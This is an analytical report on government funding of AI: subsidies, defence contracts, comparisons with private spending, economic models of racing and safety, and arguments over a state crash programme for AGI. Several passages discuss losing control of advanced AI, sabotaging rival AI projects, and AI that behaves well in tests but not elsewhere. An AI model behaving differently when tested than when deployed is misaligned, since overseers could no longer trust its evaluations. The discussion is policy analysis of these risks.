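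Gil also said that AI models can be 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. The effect on a whole project depends on how much of its time is spent on work that AI can speed up. Suppose a new alloy takes one year of computer simulation and four years of making and testing samples. If AI makes the simulation 1,000 times faster, the project takes about four years instead of five. To halve the total time, researchers must also speed up the laboratory work. Genesis funds robotic laboratories for this purpose, and their results will be a better guide to Genesis's value than the speed of its computers.

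### Military agreements with AI companies

In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop military uses for their most capable models. The department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing.

The agreements pay companies to build prototypes, so they begin much like research contracts. American law then lets the department buy a successful prototype in quantity without holding another competition, and the prospect of that order is the pull.

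Even the full $200 million would have been about 1.5 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. In 1962, by contrast, the government bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped. Military orders can lead an AI company to adapt its models for secret networks or defence planning, but they are too small to be its main reason for building better models. The department also has less power over a supplier with many other customers, as its early 2026 dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use showed.

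### Chinese funds and computing vouchers

Chinese governments at several levels give AI push funding through subsidies. Beijing's city government committed 100 million yuan a year, about $14 million, to help companies pay for the computing power behind large AI models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes.

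Qian and colleagues modelled an AI company that sells computing and a general model to two competing firms, which adapt the model for their own customers. Under their assumptions, a computing subsidy benefits consumers only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. A subsidy that does not benefit consumers today may do so later, as better chips make computing cheaper. The result concerns firms that adapt existing models, so it does not show whether subsidies help a company train a leading one.

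The national funds are much bigger. In 2024 China set up the third phase of its chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, and in early 2025 it added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI. Both funds buy shares in companies. As with a grant, the state pays up front and loses its money if a company fails, but it shares in the profits if the company does well. Such a fund adds most when private investors are unwilling to wait for returns, which is more plausible for a chip equipment factory than for a popular chatbot.

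### Contests, purchase promises and shared computers

South Korea combined push funding with a knockout contest. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national AI models and promised them computing power, data and other support worth about 530 billion won, or $390 million. It wanted models at least 95 per cent as good as the world's leading models. It planned to review the teams every six months and cut their number to two by 2027.

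In January 2026 South Korea's government dropped two teams. One was led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used part of a Chinese model although the rules required original work. South Korea wanted independence from foreign suppliers as well as capable AI, and accepted duplicated work to get it. If it had only wanted capable AI quickly, building on a free Chinese model would have been sensible.

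Britain offers the purest example of pull funding for AI. In November 2025 it promised to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for British start-ups' AI chips, if the chips met a performance standard. This is an advance market commitment. A performance standard suits chips because engineers can measure their speed and energy use. A government order may also help a start-up win private customers.

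The amount is small, however. A leading AI chip costs roughly $30,000, so £100 million would buy about 4,000, while a big new data centre uses 100,000 or more. Designing an advanced chip can cost several hundred million dollars, so the promise is unlikely to make anyone start a new design, though it might help a company that has nearly finished its chip find buyers.

The European Union mainly pays for shared computers. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies access to public supercomputers and advice on using them. It also plans up to five much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund of public and private money. The computing time is push funding, and it helps most when a good team cannot afford to rent the same chips from a cloud company.

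### What police data did for Chinese companies

Government contracts can also give a company data, which can be more useful than money. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese face-recognition firms that worked for local police. A firm that analyses surveillance video for the police can train its software on that video, then reuse what the software has learned in a commercial product, such as a system that lets employees into an office.

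The researchers recorded the software that each firm registered with the government and sorted it into products for the state and products for commercial customers. They then compared contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras to contracts with forces that had few. Both kinds gave a firm revenue and an official customer, but only the first gave it large amounts of video.

Firms developed substantially more commercial software after contracts that came with more data than after those that came with less. This is strong evidence that the data mattered, because an effect of money or reputation alone should have appeared after both kinds of contract. It also shows that government work did not simply take engineers away from commercial products.

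Cities with many cameras may differ from others in ways that the comparison missed, and a count of software products is a poor measure of their quality. More importantly, the finding may not apply to other kinds of AI. Chinese police had far more video of faces than any start-up could collect, whereas language models learn mostly from text and computer code that companies can find without the state's help. Software counts also leave out the harm to the people in the videos, who had not agreed to be filmed or to have their faces used to train commercial products.

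### Public and private spending compared

At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors that it expected to spend about $200 billion on buildings and equipment that year. Alphabet, which owns Google, expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Taking the middle of each range gives:

$200 billion + $180 billion + $125 billion = $505 billion

Most of this was for AI data centres, though Amazon's figure also covers warehouses. The total leaves out Microsoft, Oracle and the AI companies that rent computers from others.

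The table gives a generous estimate of one year's spending under the public programmes. The estimate assumes governments spend the Chinese and European funds over five years and everything else in a single year.

| Programme | Announced total | Counted for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | $5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| US defence agreements | Up to $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
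| China's chip and AI funds | About $57 billion | $11.4 billion |
| South Korea's model contest | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Britain's chip commitment | $0.13 billion | $0.1 billion |
| EU gigafactory fund | About $23 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Total | | $22.3 billion |

The $22.3 billion is 4.4 per cent of the $505 billion. The three companies planned to spend about $1.4 billion a day, so they would spend as much as the $5 billion for Genesis in under four days, and as much as the $293 million of the March call in about five hours.

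The comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect, because companies use many of their chips to answer customers' questions rather than for research. But even if only a tenth of their spending helped develop new AI, that would be more than twice the public total. Proposed state projects to build superhuman AI would therefore need far larger budgets than any of these programmes.

When private spending is this high, giving more money to the leading AI companies probably adds little. They already have strong reasons to invest, so a subsidy may replace money they would have spent anyway. It may also raise prices, as Goolsbee found with scientists' pay. Factories can make only so many advanced chips in a year, so if a government buys 10,000, there may be 10,000 fewer for others. Public money is more likely to add something in universities, small companies and sciences that the big companies neglect.

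### Ideas and computing power

AI progress comes from spending on data centres and also from better algorithms, the methods for training or running a model, which get more ability from the same chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure.

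If ideas matter this much, 4 per cent of the spending could produce more than 4 per cent of the progress. A university group with a few million dollars might find a method that saves every company a tenth of its computing costs. On an annual computing bill of $10 billion, that would save $1 billion a year. The university would earn almost none of that money, and Arrow expected markets to spend too little in such cases.

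But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers must test their ideas on large models. Academics without many chips can propose a method but may be unable to show it works at the scale companies need. This strengthens the case for public computing centres. It also suggests that a government that buys supercomputers while cutting research grants may have too few people with ideas to test on them.

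### Where the state is still decisive

Data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity, and a new connection to the grid can take years. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that stay useful for five years. If the chips sit idle for a year because there is no power, the company loses about $2 billion of their value, eight times what the Energy Department set aside for its July awards. Quicker approval could therefore speed up AI more than a grant would, at little cost to taxpayers. The department has also offered companies federal land for data centres, including at its Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina.

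Governments can also use this kind of power to slow AI down. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to computing power from such data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The forecast comes from people with an interest in the outcome, but few of the subsidies described above have any estimate of time gained or lost.

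The state also holds data that no company can collect. The Genesis Mission plans to use the health records and genetic data of American veterans, eight decades of nuclear research and more than 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of NASA observations. The Chinese study suggests that such access could lead to commercial products as well as science. The government can ask for something in return, such as a share of the results or strict privacy rules, and it has more bargaining power before it hands over the data.

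The government is the first and sometimes the only buyer of AI that designs nuclear weapons components or works with secret intelligence. In these markets, the promise of future orders can attract a lot of private money. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing infrastructure for US government customers, according to PYMNTS. That is ten times the federal commitment to the Genesis Mission, and Amazon will recover it only if agencies buy enough computing power.

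## Does speeding up a dangerous technology make it more dangerous?

Faster progress makes a technology more dangerous if safeguards fall behind or if developers cut corners to beat their rivals. It can also reduce the danger by shortening the time people spend in a risky situation. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from, and nobody has measured that well for AI. Most of the evidence comes from economic models, supported by a few studies of real competition and purchases.

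The usual argument against acceleration is that public money speeds up a dangerous capability more than it speeds up the safeguards, so people live unprotected for longer. Suppose scientists are 20 years away from a technology that lets anyone make new viruses and 50 years away from a reliable defence, and that each year in between carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through those 30 years safely is 97.0 per cent. If funding brings the technology forward by ten years but not the defence, the unprotected period lasts 40 years and the chance falls to 96.1 per cent. If funding brings both forward by ten years, the chance stays at 97.0 per cent.

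Public money is most likely to bring a capability sooner when no company would have paid for the project, as with the atomic bomb. It is less likely to do so for frontier AI, where companies far outspend governments. A subsidy that replaces private money adds little to total spending, so it adds little progress or danger.

### Does safety keep up when computing gets cheaper?

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects safety. The model can represent a subsidy, such as the computing vouchers Chinese cities offer. In the model, several developers compete to build the best AI system. Each divides its computing power between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts every developer.

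A developer that uses *X*ₚ of compute on performance and *X*ₛ on safety achieves:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds of safety, which is the chance of no disaster divided by the chance of a disaster. Odds of 1 mean a 50 per cent chance of safety. *A* and *B* describe how productive the developer is. *α* and *β* describe how much the result grows with extra compute, so a value of 0.5 means that four times the compute gives twice the result.

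The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. When performance rises by 1 per cent, the odds of safety fall by about *θ* per cent. A high *θ* means a high safety tax, because a developer has to give up a lot of performance to stay safe. *θ* can also be close to zero or negative, as with self-driving cars. Few people would buy one that was fast but often crashed, so its maker has to improve safety and performance together.

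Putting the first equation into the second gives:

*s* = (*A* / *B*^*θ*) × *X*ₛ^*α* × *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*)

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and the developer uses *c* times as much of it for both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies the odds of safety by *c*^*α*, while the extra performance divides them by *c*^(*θβ*). The odds therefore change by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*), so they fall if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

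The table shows what happens when a developer with a 50 per cent chance of safety doubles its compute, keeps the same split, and has *α* and *β* of 0.5. The last column assumes two such developers, either of which could cause a disaster.

| *θ* | Change in the odds of safety | New chance that one developer is safe | New chance that both are safe (25% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 54% | 30% |
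| 1 | None | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 41% | 17% |

Real developers would change their split in response to the new price and to their rivals. Jensen and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the point at which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. They found the same condition: for identical rivals, cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if *θ* exceeds *α*/*β*. They tested this on many combinations of values but did not prove it.

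Researchers could therefore use the model to measure whether safeguards fall behind, but they have little data so far. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, which suggests a low safety tax. But those models answered questions in a chat window, and the result may not hold for AI agents that work for hours without supervision.

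### Helping one developer

A government could also subsidise a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can use its cheap compute for safety. But a modest subsidy may make a disaster more likely, because the race is still close and the favoured developer uses much of its extra compute to improve performance.

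The result for large subsidies depends on the doubtful assumption that performance decides who wins but not how much the winner earns. An AI company with no rivals would still earn more from a better product, so it might keep putting compute into performance.

The risk also depends on which developer gets help. If the safety tax is fairly high, helping the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. Helping the weaker developer can be safer when the tax is low, since it might otherwise neglect safety to catch up.

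In the model, subsidising the more careful developer is reliably right only if the other developer thinks safety is far easier than it is, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer. Once it is ahead, it can spend more on safety, and its worried rival will not take big risks to catch up. If the worried developer gets the subsidy, the other one cuts corners.

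These results come from a simple model in which compute is the only input, developers all choose at once, and none can enter or leave the race. The model also leaves out when the technology arrives, so it cannot show whether a subsidy leaves less time to learn about safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes arrival time in its model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In that model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

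### Do rivals really cut corners?

The best evidence that racing lowers quality comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied scientists who work out the 3D structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that takes longer to improve its work risks losing that credit to a rival. The scientists deposit each structure in a shared database, which includes standard measures of how well it fits the experimental data.

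Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how important its structure would be. The more promising proteins attracted more competing teams. Those teams finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures.

Teams finished important proteins faster, which would be unexpected if those proteins were simply harder to study. Hill and Stein also found that the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker at publicly funded research centres whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. This suggests that competition caused much of the poor quality, and that push funding can reduce it when the recipients do not have to race.

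However, quality is not the same as safety. Another team can redo a poor protein structure, and the scientist who published it suffers little harm. An AI developer would suffer from a disaster it caused, which gives it more reason to be careful, but there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

### Risk per year and risk per step

The strongest argument for speed is that some dangers grow with the time people are exposed to them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes the risk of living with a technology from the risk of developing the next one. For example, two hostile countries with nuclear missiles run a risk every year, even if neither builds anything new. By contrast, the risk of switching on an AI system with unknown abilities comes from taking that step, however long the developer waited beforehand.

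Speed affects these risks differently. In the table, "twice the speed" means going through the same stages of technology in half the time.

| Source of danger | Chance of survival at normal speed | Chance of survival at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.1% risk each year, in a dangerous period that normally lasts 50 years | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| Ten steps with a 0.5% risk each at any speed | 95.1% | 95.1% |
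| Ten steps with a risk that rises from 0.5% to 1% each when developers hurry | 95.1% | 90.4% |

If the risk per year is constant, doubling the speed cuts a 50-year dangerous period to 25 years and roughly halves the chance of catastrophe. If the risk per step is fixed, speed makes no difference, because people take the same steps either way. If hurrying makes each step riskier, speed increases the danger.

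Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the first case to argue that slowing down can be a mistake. If the world went back to the technology of 1924, each year might be safer for a while, but people would live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again. Stopping permanently at a dangerous stage is worse, because even a small yearly risk makes a catastrophe inevitable eventually.

*Existential Risk and Growth* also argues that economic growth can make people willing to pay more for safety. As people get richer, they value extra spending less and staying alive more. Risk may therefore rise as a society invents dangerous technologies, then fall as it spends more on controlling them. In the paper's example, jumping ahead today by ten years of technological progress raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65 per cent. The 2025 version, by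 Trammell and Aschenbrenner, concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

### When the case for speed fails

Speeding up technology helps only if there is a safer time ahead. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted, without strong reasons, that the danger is temporary. They argue that it is temporary because richer societies will buy more safety.

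That requires governments to act on the risk in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if an advanced AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption increases the risk of extinction, society may underestimate that risk and fail to reduce it. In a 2019 online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the growth model, Carl Shulman objected that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered.

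The argument assumes that everything speeds up together, which is its most important limit when applied to public funding. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safeguards improve at a fixed pace. Survival was possible at the original speed, but the acceleration makes catastrophe certain. A general increase in science funding may come close to speeding everything up together, but a subsidy for building more capable AI does not, unless AI safety speeds up with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also stress that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

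### What a month of delay is worth

A slowdown can be useful if researchers spend the time making later systems safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combined this benefit with both kinds of risk in a model of the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment is:

danger per month = (risk of using the current system + risk per step × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

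*S* is what researchers have learned about safety so far. With Gan's numbers, each month of safety research reduces all later danger by about 8 per cent. A month's delay therefore makes future systems safer, but it also means using the current system for another month.

Delaying a dangerous technology lowers the total risk when the later danger is large enough that reducing it outweighs the risk added by waiting. Suppose an AI lab's current system carries a 1 per cent risk each month, and the systems it has yet to build carry a total risk of 30 per cent. If waiting a month reduces that later risk to about 28 per cent, the total, including the extra month with the current system, is 28.6 per cent. But if the later systems carried a risk of only 5 per cent, waiting would raise the total to 5.6 per cent.

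In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs get through the whole period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on each lab's compute for capability research, set at the level best for the three labs together, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 per cent.

The labs race anyway because going faster improves each lab's chance of commercial leadership, and each considers only its own share of the extra danger it creates. If one lab slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In the model, such an agreement can lower the risk through better safety work, but it does not slow the race.

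The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures are not forecasts. Gan also tests a starting risk of 25 per cent. The result depends on safety research advancing at a steady pace, however capable AI becomes. If better AI made safety researchers much more productive, a month of delay before that AI arrived would achieve less.

### Faster science and engineered pandemics

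Faster progress may be worth it even if it adds some danger. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighed the benefits of faster science as a whole against the danger that biology would soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had started out thinking faster science was obviously good.

Clancy imagined pausing science for one year. The world would lose that year's discoveries, but the dangerous period would also start a year later. He estimated that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25 per cent and provides a little over half of that year's normal gain in life expectancy. He assumed these benefits take an average of 74 years to reach people around the world, whereas an engineered virus could spread in weeks.

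In a simplified version of the comparison, a parent cares about a future child and grandchild, and the dangerous period begins when the child is born. An extra year of danger gives the child an additional chance *d* of dying, in which case the grandchild is never born either. The expected loss is therefore 2*d* lifetimes. The year of science would improve the grandchild's life by about 0.39 per cent. The loss and the gain are equal when *d* is about 0.19 per cent. In Clancy's more realistic model, the break-even point is 0.13 per cent.

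To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used a 2022 forecasting tournament. It included up to 89 "superforecasters", who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, and 14 biosecurity specialists. The two groups debated each other before giving their final answers, but they still disagreed widely. The table shows what he inferred from their forecasts.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
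|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of death per person, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Risk of human extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| How much the long-run future must be worth for faster science to be a mistake | 19,000 to 91,000 years of today's world welfare | 95 to 472 years of today's world welfare |

If the risk of extinction is left out, the benefits of faster science clearly outweigh the harms. Even the specialists' estimate of deaths is less than a third of the level at which the harms would equal the benefits, although that estimate is equivalent to a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years.

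Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy everything people might enjoy later. With the specialists' figures, Clancy's preferred model implies that a year of science is worth about eight days of the whole world's present welfare. A 1 in 4,375 chance of losing a future worth 95 years of that welfare is an expected loss of the same eight days. Anyone who thinks civilisation could last for many centuries would then prefer the pause. With the superforecasters' figures, the pause is better only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare.

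Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that people who feared AI most also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. Even if the specialists are right, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that a pause would come too late. He sees another even chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, for example, roughly 5 per cent of new scientific papers were about the disease. Multiplying these chances gives:

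0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = about 6 per cent

He estimates a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He accepts that this does not settle the matter, because a 6 per cent chance of a very large loss can outweigh a 94 per cent chance of a modest gain. He recommends funding faster science and, separately, work to reduce its risks.

The result does not apply directly to AI. Clancy excluded AI because most of its progress comes from companies rather than university science. A similar calculation for AI would need its own estimates of the benefits and the danger, and its result would probably also depend mostly on the chance of extinction.

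### When the technology does what the buyer wants

These models all treat danger as an accident or as misuse by outsiders. But a government can also do harm by using a technology as it intended. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied purchases of face-recognition software by Chinese local governments.

They found that local governments bought more face-recognition software after protests in their area. To test whether the software helped suppress later protests, they used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather led to fewer protests in places that had already bought more of the software than in places that had bought less. This makes it more likely that the software itself had an effect, although those places may also have tightened control in other ways.

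The companies that won the contracts later developed more software for both the government and commercial customers, and were more likely to export it. The purchases therefore worked as pull funding usually should, giving the buyer a useful product and advancing the industry. The software harmed protesters because it worked well, so making it more reliable would not have protected them.

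## Should a state run a crash programme for advanced AI?

A crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would probably do little to speed up advanced AI, because companies already spend several times as much. It could also prompt rival states to speed up their own work or attack the programme. Security and control are better reasons for a state project, but a government could do much of the work on both without building the AI itself. By early December 2026, no government had publicly started such a programme, and two of the leading American companies were discussing limits on AI progress.

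### The case for a state project

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. They wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the project to have a DX rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders first. The contracts would probably be push funding. The rating would add no money or chips, but would make other buyers wait.

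Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Asked whether people could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. His preference is a reason to care who builds AGI first, but it does not make AGI easier to control.

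Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the growth model in the previous section, had made a fuller case in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading AI companies will more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He presents this mainly as a forecast and expects the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

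One of Aschenbrenner's reasons is the risk of theft. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. He doubts that a private company can protect its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies.

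If that is right, the government should help to guard the companies, but that is not in itself a reason to speed them up. A faster programme with poor security would also give China better models to steal. State control does not guarantee secrecy either, since Soviet spies obtained bomb designs from the Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that no company's chief executive should command what may become the world's most powerful weapon, and that elected governments have better checks on such power. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, because Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice-president. Aschenbrenner suggests having the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

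His most interesting argument is that a merged project could be more careful. Suppose two American companies are nine months ahead of China but only one month apart. The leader cannpause for more than a month without being overtaken by the other. If they merged, they could spend up to nine months on safety and still finish first. But this works only if China does not speed up in response and the project's leaders are willing to use up their lead.

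### What would the money add?

A programme as large as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak would cost about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That would add at most a fifth to what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to invest in 2026, and less if the government had to outbid them for the same chips and engineers.

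Merging the companies might achieve more than funding them. Three companies with a million chips each could train one model on three million. But the country would have one attempt instead of three. The project could keep separate teams, but that would give up some of the benefit of pooling the chips. A merger would also take time, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to be late and clumsy. He notes that when officials first took up atomic research, Enrico Fermi received only $6,000, and that the physicist Leo Szilárd blamed official slowness for at least a year's delay.

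### Would rivals let it finish?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state project would invite sabotage. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to build AI that could disarm them, they could steal the work, hack the computers to spoil the training or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter each country from trying to dominate the other.

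The threat is plausible, but less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A satellite can photograph a huge data centre but can't detect a better algorithm, so a rival might attack too late or over a false alarm. A private company close to the same breakthrough would give rivals the same reason to attack. But if Congress openly funded a programme to win a race, rivals would have less doubt about what the United States intended.

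*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, reaches a similar conclusion. People who want a race usually assume that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that this assumption, if true, also makes the race extremely dangerous, because a state that expects to lose has good reason to go to war first, hurried developers may lose control of the AI, and the winning government may become too powerful for its own democracy to restrain.

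They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to race. The table gives made-up values for how good each outcome is for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 8 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 60 per cent. Inspections that make each country more confident that the other will hold back could therefore stop the race.

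But if winning alone is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is better whatever the rival does, and inspections by themselves cannot help. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and many supporters of a state project think it describes the real situation. Much of the disagreement is about whether a country that won the race would be better off than if nobody had raced. That depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of the AI it has built, which nobody can yet estimate well.

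### Races against rivals who were not racing

The United States has twice rushed to build a weapon because it misjudged what a rival was doing. The scientists who pressed for the atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. But in June 1942, when the Manhattan Project was only just starting to grow, German leaders decided against a large programme, partly because their experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war.

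The second mistake was about long-range missiles. After the Soviet Union tested one and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, a government panel warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the research institute RAND, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* that a secret estimate in 1961 found only four. The United States had about 40 at the time.

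These beliefs were understandable when people formed them. German chemists had discovered fission, and nobody outside Germany could check what its physicists were doing. A government may also be right to act on a fear that is probably false. Suppose that losing a race would do ten times as much harm as sprinting, and that sprinting would certainly prevent the loss. Sprinting is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival is racing is above 10 per cent. If sprinting is half as harmful as losing, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. A sprint to build AI that its makers may not be able to control therefore requires better evidence that a rival is racing than a sprint to build an ordinary weapon.

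Intelligence agencies can underestimate a rival as well as overestimate one. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, a month after the CIA had judged mid-1953 the most likely date. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union also had more long-range missiles than the United States. That does not justify the earlier forecasts, however, and the Soviet Union may have built some of those missiles in response to the American build-up.

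Carrying on after the evidence has changed is harder to defend. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and officials pressed him to keep his reason secret so that others would not follow. The United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

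Unlike wartime Germany, China plainly has capable competitors, since its companies publish strong AI models, but it is uncertain whether its government is secretly racing to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had only "threadbare evidence" for its call to race. Kuiken's advice not to wait for intelligence makes this problem worse, because a government that treats a lack of evidence as a reason to hurry would have been wrong both times. A government could instead watch for large unexplained purchases of chips and electricity, or for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

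### Does AI meet the conditions for a crash programme?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed had targets that were easy to check, but it would be hard to tell whether a programme had achieved AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people "across all cognitive domains" and would beat the sharpest minds at every task. No single test could show that, since a model may be excellent at mathematics but poor at running an office. Managers could set narrower goals, such as automating AI research, but they would also need to know whether the result was safe, and an AI that behaves well in tests may not do so elsewhere. As with the prize for a better battery, people under pressure to reach a measurable goal would have reason to neglect safety.

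The government also would not be the main buyer of advanced AI. It was the only customer for atomic bombs, while AI companies sell to businesses and consumers all over the world. This makes AI more like electricity, which every army needs but no government had to develop in secret. The comparison has limits, because training the best models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which a government can control more easily than it could control knowledge of electricity. But it can restrict chips without taking over the companies that use them.

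Companies already know how to make AI more capable, so a crash programme aimed at capability would mostly be an engineering project, like Apollo. But nobody knows how to make sure that an AI much more intelligent than people would do what people want. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes this as an open research problem that may take longer to solve than AGI takes to build. A programme with a deadline could therefore produce a working AI with no proven way to control it. The search for an HIV vaccine similarly had money and a target date but lacked the necessary science.

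### Other roles for the state

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, propose an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. They fear that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, as happened with nuclear power. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest to build giant projects, since China adds about five times as much electricity generation each year. Their programme would help small businesses adopt AI, expand the power supply, and pay for safety research and for technical approaches that companies neglect.

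Money for neglected research is more likely to add to what would happen anyway than another subsidy for the leading companies. But the plan has seven broad aims and no single target, so it looks more like American energy research after 1973 than like Apollo. Chessen and Martell also credit Apollo with many useful spin-offs, but Kantor and Whalley found no local productivity gains from NASA's spending.

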